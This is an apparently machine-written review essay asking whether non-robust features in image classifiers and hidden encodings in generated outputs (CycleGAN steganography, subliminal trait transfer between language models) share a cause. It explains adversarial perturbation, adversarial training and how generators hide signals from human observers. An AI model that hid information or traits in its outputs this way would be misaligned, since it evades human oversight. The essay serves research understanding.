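# Are hidden encodings in model outputs and non-robust features the same phenomenon?

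## Two kinds of signal that people do not see

Neural networks respond to patterns in images and text that people do not notice. Some of these patterns are in ordinary photographs, and image classifiers learn them during training. Others are in the output of generative models, which produce pictures and text. Researchers have suggested more than once that the two kinds of pattern are the same phenomenon. If they are, a defence against one might also protect against the other.

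Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started with photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each image too slightly for people to notice, but enough that an existing classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with frogs marked as trucks, for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

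The other finding comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017). The researchers trained CycleGAN, an image translator, to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps back into photographs. One photograph showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof. That area looked solid grey in the map CycleGAN made from the photograph, but when CycleGAN turned the map back into a photograph, the dots were in the right places.

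Ilyas and colleagues attribute their result to non-robust features. A feature is any pattern that a classifier can measure in an image. A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary data, but a small change to the image can reverse its link to the label. A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after any change of the allowed size. The rooftop dots are an example of a hidden encoding, which is information that a model has placed in its output, by design or not, and that people do not notice but another model can use. The carrier is the image, text or list of numbers that holds either kind of signal, and the reader is the model that responds to it.

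### How a small change fools a classifier

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them, one for each colour of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network combines these numbers through layers of adjustable weights to give a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The loss measures the network's error and is large when the correct class gets a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives how quickly the loss rises or falls as each weight increases slightly. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

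The same calculation works on pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, held the weights fixed, computed the gradient for the image, and moved every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the amount each pixel changes. $\eta$ is an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, computed to make a model give a wrong or chosen output. The altered image $x + \eta$ is an adversarial example.

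Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes are enough. Their example is a unit that multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the rise is about $31m$. No pixel visibly changes, but the effect is about the same as switching 31 inputs from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message in an innocent-looking carrier), because the unit responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

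*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual ways to measure the size of a perturbation. L-infinity is the largest change to any one number, so changing every number in an image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Turning one greyscale pixel from white to black has an L2 size of 1.0, and changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 has an L2 size of about 0.55. Ilyas and colleagues allowed an L2 size of 0.5 for their mislabelled photographs, half that of the single-pixel change but spread over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither measure matches human perception exactly.

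Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each training image, the inner step searches the set $S$ of allowed perturbations for the one that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images perturbed this way. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training correctly labelled 95.25% of unmodified test images, but 0.0% after an attack of L2 size 0.5. Their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 90.83% of the unmodified images and 70.90% after the same attack.

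Random noise is no substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits against adversarial perturbations, and its error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size instead left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Adversarial perturbations cause errors because of their direction, and random noise almost never points in that direction.

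### Encoders, students and adapters

Hiding information on purpose takes an encoder, which writes a message into a carrier, and a decoder, which recovers it. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained two networks together to do this. The encoder took a photograph and a string of bits and produced an altered photograph that looked the same. The decoder had to recover the bits from the altered photograph alone. Their loss had three parts: the difference between the two photographs, the errors in the recovered bits, and the success of a third network at telling altered photographs from untouched ones. The third network performs steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages. CycleGAN has a similar pair of networks, one to draw the map and one to redraw the photograph, though nobody designed it to hide anything.

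Information also passes between models through distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, describes a speech recogniser that reached 44.5% test accuracy after training on 3% of the usual data with ordinary labels. It reached 57.0% when trained on the same 3% with a teacher's probabilities as targets, close to the 58.9% from the full training set with ordinary labels. The teacher had trained on all the data, and its probabilities passed on much of what the other 97% contained.

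In that experiment the student learned the task that the teacher was performing. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a student on lists of numbers from a teacher prompted to prefer owls. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect occurs only if the teacher and student derive from the same trained model, called the base model, or from base models that behave very much alike.

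Their student learned by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of data. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $d$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can take. In the language model GPT-3, $d$ is 12,288, so a square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 2, $B$ and $A$ together hold 49,152. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning first grows and then shrinks as the rank rises.

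### What "the same phenomenon" could mean

The weakest form of the claim is that people notice neither signal. This is hard to dispute but says little, because it describes the observer. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because, in ordinary training, a non-robust feature is as good as any other pattern that predicts the label. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) use the term "subliminal effects" in a similarly broad way, for any case where training on data that appears to teach one behaviour causes large, unexpected changes in a separate domain. Even at this level, people miss the two signals for different reasons. The change in an altered photograph is too faint to see, while every digit in a list of numbers is legible but people see no connection with owls.

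A stronger claim is that both signals occupy the same part of the carrier. This might be the rapid variation from pixel to pixel in an image, as opposed to the broad shapes, or the choice between equally suitable words in a text. But a shared location is weak evidence of a shared origin. Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is the smallest change the file can record. A classical steganography method described by Zhu and colleagues hides messages in those same bits without using a neural network.

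Most researchers who link the two phenomena look for an even stronger connection, a single property of neural networks that produces both. Zhu and colleagues started from the sensitivity of networks to tiny perturbations. They reasoned that if such a change can make a classifier give a wrong answer, a decoder should be able to extract a message from a similar change. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates the connection more literally, with a single linear layer, deliberately made vulnerable, that leaves natural images unaffected and turns adversarial examples into hidden target pictures.

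More recent proposals point to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which some features falsely activate others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) gives this explanation for adversarial examples, and *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes a parallel one for subliminal learning.

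HiDDeN and the vulnerable layer show that the same property can support both hidden encodings and non-robust features when someone designs for it. CycleGAN encoded rooftop details and a language model encoded a preference for owls without anyone designing them to, so those cases need separate evidence of a common cause. That evidence must also rule out the possibility that the two phenomena have different causes. Ilyas and colleagues trace non-robust features to the data, so a classifier may be vulnerable because of what its training images contain, while a hidden encoding may depend on the particular network that produced it.

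A fourth claim, that the same defences work against both signals, will matter most to anyone who has to defend a system. A common cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Two unrelated signals may vanish under the same blur simply because both are faint. Conversely, Zhu and colleagues got hidden messages to survive JPEG compression, which might otherwise have removed them, by simulating the compression during training. The messages still relied on the same sensitivity as before.

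### Four questions for the comparison

Four questions help to separate these claims, and they apply to any carrier.

The signal might correlate with the true class of the object in the picture, with the details of one source image, or with a trait of the model that produced the carrier. Any classifier of the same objects could use a signal that correlates with the class, whereas a record of one image's details, such as a roof, helps only to reconstruct those details.

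A signal can get into its carrier in several ways. A camera may have recorded it along with everything else, or somebody may have computed it from a gradient. An encoder may have learned to embed it because the loss fell whenever the decoder recovered more. It may also be a by-product, present in a model's outputs only because that model produced them. The origin matters for defence. Further training can produce an encoding that gets around an obstacle if embedding the signal lowers the loss, which is not the case for a by-product.

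Signals differ in which models respond to them and when. A classifier responds to an adversarial example as soon as it processes the image, while a student model responds to a signal only after training on many examples that carry it. Researchers call it transfer when a signal made with one model affects another. Transfer may reach networks with different designs and training samples, or only a single decoder that trained alongside the encoder.

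The last question is what destroys the signal. Candidates include noise, blur and compression for images, and rewording and filtering for text. These all act on the image or text itself. Adversarial training instead changes the model, so a signal that no longer affects one protected model may still affect another that someone runs or trains on the same data.

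## Non-robust features in image classifiers

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, in which the label $y$ of an image $x$ is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number. They shift and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, which puts strong and faint patterns on the same footing. A feature is useful, or more exactly $\rho$-useful for some positive number $\rho$, if it correlates with the label:

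$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[f(x)\,y\right]\ge\rho$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the images come from, and the product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign. A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the average is still at least $\gamma$ after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} f(x+\delta)\,y\right]\ge\gamma$$

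$\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum corresponds to the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. An attacker can therefore make its average correlation with the label negative, so the feature becomes evidence for the wrong class.

An example with two numbers shows how this happens. Suppose number A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Number B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. If both follow a bell curve, the sign of A gives the right class 84% of the time and the sign of B 98% of the time. B predicts the class better because it varies so little around its averages, even though they are close together. If an attacker shifts both numbers by 0.2 against the label,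 A's averages shrink to ±0.8 and its accuracy falls to 79%, while B's averages change sign and its accuracy falls to 2%. On the scale that the definitions use, A's correlation with the label goes from 0.71 to 0.57, and B's from 0.89 to −0.89.

The best combination of the two gives B 40 times the weight of A, since each feature's weight should equal its average divided by its variance. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time on ordinary data and 7.6% of the time after the shift. Ordinary training leads to such weights because the loss depends only on how well the weighted features match the label. Under adversarial training, a large weight on B increases the loss.

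### Four altered data sets

The definitions do not establish that real photographs contain features like B. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select which features to keep. They built four altered versions of their training data, trained new networks on each in the ordinary way, and tested those networks on unaltered photographs.

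The robust set keeps the features that an adversarially trained network uses. The layer just before the network's output turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, which Ilyas and colleagues treat as its features. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, so that its features came as close as possible to those of $x$:

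$$\min_{x_r}\left\|g(x_r)-g(x)\right\|_2$$

The finished image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. The starting image was chosen at random, so whatever remained of it had no connection with that label. On CIFAR-10, a new network trained on these images correctly labelled 85.4% of unaltered test images, and 48.2% after an attack of L2 size 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs scored 4.5% after the same attack. At an L2 size of 0.5, the new network scored 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for the adversarially trained network. Changing the data alone therefore gave some robustness, but much less than adversarial training did.

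The non-robust set came from the same procedure, with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The finished images mostly look like the random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to people. A new network trained on these images still scored 87.7% on unaltered test images, but only 0.8% after the attack of size 0.25.

The other two sets contain adversarial examples labelled with the attack's target class. The mislabelled frogs described earlier come from the random-label set, in which Ilyas and colleagues chose each target class at random. In the permuted-label set, the target was always the next class in the list, and the first class was the target for the last. They changed each image with 100 gradient steps that lowered an ordinary classifier's loss for the target class. They also built both sets from restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs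 in nine broad animal classes such as dogs, birds and crabs. For these versions, they limited the L2 norm of each image's change to 3.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Permuted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The permuted-label scores are lower but provide stronger evidence. An image's visible content has almost no connection with its label in the random-label set, whereas in the permuted-label set it predicts the label perfectly, but in a way that is wrong for ordinary photographs, because every image with a given label shows the class before it. A network that learned only that link would get nearly every unaltered test image wrong. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned the patterns in the perturbations and relied on them more than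 on the visible animals and vehicles.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also shifting the test labels by one class. The network matched these shifted labels on only 16.2% of images. They also built a permuted-label set from an adversarially trained network, whose gradients should contain few non-robust features. Training on that set reversed the result, and the network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, so it did not depend on quirks of the usual test images. The random-label network scored 55% there and the permuted-label network 44%.

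These results show that the signal in a typical adversarial perturbation correlates with the class of the object, even in unaltered photographs. The signal also does not seem to be specific to the network that produced it, because the robust and non-robust sets gave the same results when the new network had a different architecture.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which they could calculate the vulnerability exactly. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The clouds have opposite centres, $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$, and the same spread, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes:

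$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\cdot\mu_*,\Sigma_*)$$

The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_*^{-1}$ divides by the variance in each direction, which is why B has 40 times the weight of A.

This gives the data their own distance measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in standard deviations. The attacker's limit is set in ordinary straight-line distance. A shift of 0.2 in either number counts equally toward that limit, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation in A and four standard deviations in B. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a step is short in straight-line distance but long in Mahalanobis distance.

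One theorem turns the mismatch into a quantity. It gives the attacker a penalty $C$ on the size of the perturbation instead of a fixed limit, and calculates how much the attack adds to the loss of the ordinary classifier in $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\right)^2\right]-d$$

In two dimensions with a penalty of 2, for example, the attack adds 6 to the loss if the variance is 1 in both directions. If the variances are 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, it adds about 36, nearly all of it from the direction with variance 0.6. For a given total variance, the added loss is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction, because the two distance measures then agree up to a constant factor.

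Another theorem describes adversarial training in the same model. The learned centres stay where they were, but the learned covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. The term with the identity matrix $I$ adds variance in every direction, which matters most where the true variance is small. In the example of A and B, setting $1/\lambda$ to 0.04 reduces B's relative weight from 40 to about 2. Accuracy on ordinary data falls from 98.7% to 89%, but accuracy after the shift of 0.2 rises from 7.6% to 72%. The classifier has given up most of its use of a good predictor. Ilyas and colleagues note that this trade-off is not universal, and they draw a similar case in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although only adversarial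 training finds it.

Results from Gaussian data do not always carry over to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on a simple Gaussian task, a classifier can train on data from an arbitrarily strong attacker, with almost every example effectively mislabelled, and still reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test data. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model therefore explains how non-robust features could arise, but the evidence that photographs contain them comes from the altered data sets.

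### Leakage of robust features

In the random-label experiment, a perturbation towards "cat" might also slightly strengthen the visible shapes of a cat, and a new network could learn from these traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much of the result this could explain. It took the ten features of an adversarially trained linear classifier, which are provably robust to perturbations of L2 size 0.25, and trained another linear classifier on them alone. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained on the random-label version of CIFAR-10, and 6.81% when trained on the permuted-label version, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

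Goh describes the 23.5%, out of a total of 88%, as a weak lower bound on the leakage. The 88% matches the restricted ImageNet result, but Goh used CIFAR-10, for which the total is 63.3%. Robust features may therefore explain a larger share of the random-label accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. A deeper network might also extract more from the same traces than a linear classifier can.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that leakage occurs. In their example, a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust, since 0.9 still clearly indicates a cat. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a small correlation that a network can learn from. In the permuted-label set, the visible feature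 starts out correlated with the original class, and a change of 0.1 is too small to reverse that. Engstrom and colleagues had designed the set partly for this reason, and Goh's own result for it supports them.

The exchange also matters for the comparison with hidden encodings, because a perturbation too small for people to see can carry a faint trace of something they would recognise at full strength. A signal that people can't see is therefore not necessarily a non-robust feature.

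Goh found a gap in the formal definition as well. A robust, useful feature combined with a fragile pattern unrelated to the label still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation through the fragile part. The combination therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though everything informative in it is robust. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the permuted-label experiment rules out this explanation. An attack on such a feature would change only the uninformative part and leave the informative part paired with the wrong label. A network trained on the attacked images would then fail on ordinary photographs, but the network in the experiment does not.

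They accept that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in a single network rather than useful features, as with the perturbations that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks. They also regard Eric Wallace's description of the experiment as a form of distillation as compatible with their own. But they claim that fixing the flaws would not eliminate adversarial examples, because attackers could still exploit the useful features.

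### Features that depend on the training method

All of these experiments trained networks to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features also help networks that learn from images alone. They tried three methods: contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for two altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in missing patches; and diffusion modelling, which trains it to remove noise.

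Li and colleagues used four methods, including ordinary training with labels, to train networks on robust and non-robust image sets built with the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. They then froze each network and trained one linear layer to predict the class from the network's internal features. To compare methods, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 with the robust images and 0.307 with the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the non-robust images gave a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary training but only 0.141 with a diffusion model. The robust images gave 0.880 and 0.861, respectively.

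Li and colleagues also tested the other direction, using a contrastive network to build non-robust CIFAR-10 images. A new contrastive network trained on these images reached 60.0% accuracy, but a network trained on them with labels reached only 18.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training rather than real features of the images.

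This limits the account of Ilyas and colleagues more than it contradicts it. Their definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and the permuted-label experiment shows that ordinary classifiers learn such features. But a pattern in the data can be of little use to a network trained on a different task. Engstrom and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that a useful non-robust feature might be learnable only by certain architectures. Non-robust features therefore arise partly from the photographs and partly from the task the network is trained to do.

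Li and colleagues also questioned the robust set. They used AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, to test a network trained on it, allowing an L-infinity change of up to 4/255. Accuracy fell to 12.4%. Networks trained on robust images by the other methods had almost no robustness, with accuracy as low as 0.23%. Li and colleagues infer that vulnerability does not come from the data alone.

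### Are they fragments of visible features?

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, may be too slight to mean anything to a person when it appears alone, but it is part of the visible dog. On the rival view, non-robust features result from accidents in collecting the photographs and have no connection to the animal.

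To decide between these views, they trained classifiers on random-label and permuted-label data, in which only non-robust features were helpful. They then tested the classifiers on images rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should have been helpful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the random-label classifier scored between 21% and 24%, compared with 10% for guessing. Leakage could account for some of that, so the permuted-label classifier provides better evidence. It scored only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, but 22% to 24% on a reduced-size version of restricted ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%.

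The evidence is therefore weak for CIFAR-10 and fairly good for the larger photographs. It does not show how many non-robust features are fragments of visible features and how many are accidental patterns in the dataset. Springer and colleagues claim only that such fragments exist and that attackers can exploit them.

### Separating features from flaws

In 2019 the two sides agreed that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others exploit flaws in one network, but nobody had measured the proportions. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure them in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one, but from different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a feature of the data should also change these networks' outputs, while one that exploits a flaw particular to the attacked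 network's weights should barely affect them.

Their score is the distance between the four networks' average outputs for the original and perturbed images, divided by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation has as much effect as a real change of class. They call an example with a score near 0 an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, for networks trained in three ways.

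| L-infinity limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, most successful attacks at the smallest perturbation size exploit bugs, but almost none do at 8/255. With adversarial training, this drop occurs at much larger perturbations.

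Two checks support the score. Crawford and colleagues repeated the random-label and permuted-label experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. When they built both sets from bugs, meaning perturbations designed to leave the other networks unaffected, the results fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so a new network learned almost nothing from them. They also applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to the adversarial examples. Standard examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while those designed as bugs kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

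Sharpness-aware training also shows that a defence can work against one kind of adversarial example and not the other. It searches for weights that still give a low loss after being changed slightly. This removes many of the bugs, but the average L2 perturbation needed to change a feature of the data was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

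Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum, which would limit the score. Their method also assumes that networks with the same training learn the same features of the data, so a useful feature that only one network happened to learn would look like a bug.

Crawford and colleagues also respond to Li and colleagues on the robust set. In their own version of that experiment, a network trained on the robust set scored 2.0% against attacks of L-infinity size 8/255, while the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. If an extra weakness outside the data were responsible, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on the robust set to build another set by the same procedure, and the new images resembled the non-robust set. They argue that a robust feature is built from many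 non-robust ones, so a network can learn the parts from the robust set without learning the whole. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' idea of fragments, but it also means that their rebuilt test images were less free of non-robust features than the test assumed.

### Biomedical images

Most of this evidence comes from a few collections of everyday photographs. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection, which includes tissue slides, X-rays and CT scans. The adversarial perturbations changed each image by at most 4/255 in L-infinity norm. Networks trained only on the relabelled adversarial examples beat guessing on all five tasks. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 59.2% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images where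 guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia detection, where guessing gives 50%.

Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so their scores may partly reflect leakage of robust features. Their comparison with adversarial training avoids that problem and shows how much accuracy a classifier loses when it relies mainly on robust features. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

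Blur, noise, compression and changes of contrast reversed the ranking of the two networks on four of the five tasks, all but pneumonia detection. Averaged over these alterations, the ordinary network scored 24.9% on PathMNIST and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. On OctMNIST the scores were 27.7% and 60.9%. By definition, a non-robust feature only has to be fragile to perturbations computed to damage it, but in these images the networks that relied on such features were usually fragile to ordinary damage too. Mouton and colleagues tested only small, two-dimensional images and artificial alterations, so the size of the effect on full-resolution scans from another hospital is unknown.

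### When non-robust features mislead without an attack

Usefulness is an average over many images, so a useful feature can point to the wrong class in some. In the earlier example, B has the wrong sign in about 2% of ordinary cases, and its large weight can then make it outweigh a correct A. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. They compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design. There were 5,002 photographs that only the ordinary network classified correctly and 2,140 (4.3%) that only the adversarially trained network did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 to non-robust features that work against the visible content.

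They removed fine detail from the 2,140 photographs with a filter, and the ordinary network labelled 31.8% of the filtered photographs correctly. They then added the removed detail to the coarse structure of other photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The combined image received the first photograph's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they recombined a photograph's own coarse and fine parts, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. The misleading pattern therefore seems to depend on how the fine detail lines up with the rest of the same picture.

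Cropping 2% from the edges had a similar effect. It removed 738 of the group's 2,140 photographs but added 873 others, so the errors fell on different photographs but did not become rarer. The group also changed with the network. For two different architectures, typically less than 15% of the photographs in either group were in both.

Non-robust features could explain these results, but part of the pattern would appear without them. Zhang and colleagues selected the 2,140 photographs because the ordinary network got them wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and any change to the images could only raise it. Two networks with similar accuracy will also disagree on some borderline photographs whatever features they use, and a small crop will move some photographs across the decision boundary in each direction. Running the same tests on photographs where two ordinary networks disagree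 would show how much of the 31.8% recovery comes from this selection.

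## Information hidden in generated images

Non-robust features are present in photographs before any network is trained on them. In contrast, the network that generated CycleGAN's map introduced the trace of rooftop dots, since real maps contain nothing like it.

### Why CycleGAN hides information

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which translates between two kinds of image without training on matched examples. Matched examples can be impossible to collect, since no one can photograph the same animal as both a horse and a zebra, for instance. CycleGAN has two generators, networks that produce images. For aerial photographs and maps, generator $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map $F(x)$, and generator $G$ turns a map $y$ into a photograph $G(y)$. CycleGAN also has a discriminator for each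 kind of image, which learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The generators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real.

The discriminators can't make a map match its photograph. $F$ could turn every photograph into a realistic map of somewhere else, and its output would still pass. The cycle-consistency loss narrows the choice by penalising any difference between an image and the version that comes back after two translations:

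$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}=\mathbb{E}_x\left\|G(F(x))-x\right\|_1+\mathbb{E}_y\left\|F(G(y))-y\right\|_1$$

Each term sums the absolute pixel differences between the original and the reconstruction. In the full loss, the cycle term has ten times the weight of the discriminators' terms.

For photographs and maps, these demands conflict. A map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many different photographs match the same map. If $F$ produced an ordinary map, $G$ would have to fill in the missing details, and every error would add to the cycle loss. If $F$ made the details visible in the map, the discriminator would classify it as fake. Encoding the details in a signal too faint for the discriminator to detect, but strong enough for $G$ to use, keeps both losses low.

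A generated image has plenty of room for a hidden photograph. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so their lowest-order bits can hold 24 kilobytes. An uncompressed photograph of that size takes up 192 kilobytes, but a 24-kilobyte JPEG file can hold a good copy of it.

Zhu, Park and colleagues describe their model, CycleGAN, as a pair of autoencoders, which are networks that convert an image into an intermediate form and then rebuild it. In CycleGAN, the intermediate form has to look like an image of the other kind. Their examples include aerial photographs that closely match the originals after being converted to maps and back, and they present this match as the intended effect of the loss. The loss does not distinguish a reconstruction based on the visible map from one based on a hidden signal.

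### Measuring the hidden signal

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, and tested it on photographs outside the training set. In nearly every case, the reconstruction contained details that the map did not visibly show. The same happened when they trained on other kinds of image. When they raised the local contrast of the generated maps, areas that had looked empty showed fine variation that a real map did not have.

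To see what the reconstruction depended on, they added random noise $z$ to each map before $G$ turned it back into a photograph. Over 50 photographs, they measured the average change in the result:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left\|G(F(x)+z)-G(F(x))\right\|_1$$

Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too little to see, was enough to bring $V$ close to its maximum. Saving the map as a JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, did much less damage, and $V$ fell to its minimum once the noise was correlated over about two pixels. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint variation from one pixel to the next.

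Chu and colleagues also edited a tree onto a grass field in one photograph, in two different places, and recorded how each edit changed the map. Call these changes $\Delta'$ and $\Delta''$. When they added both to the original map, the reconstruction showed both trees and no unexpected flaws. Scaling a change up or down also scaled its effect almost in proportion. For small signals, then, $G$ is close to linear:

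$$G(F(x)+\Delta'+\Delta'')\approx G(F(x))+dG\,\Delta'+dG\,\Delta''$$

where $dG$ is the rate at which $G$'s output changes with its input. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the same kind of linear response.

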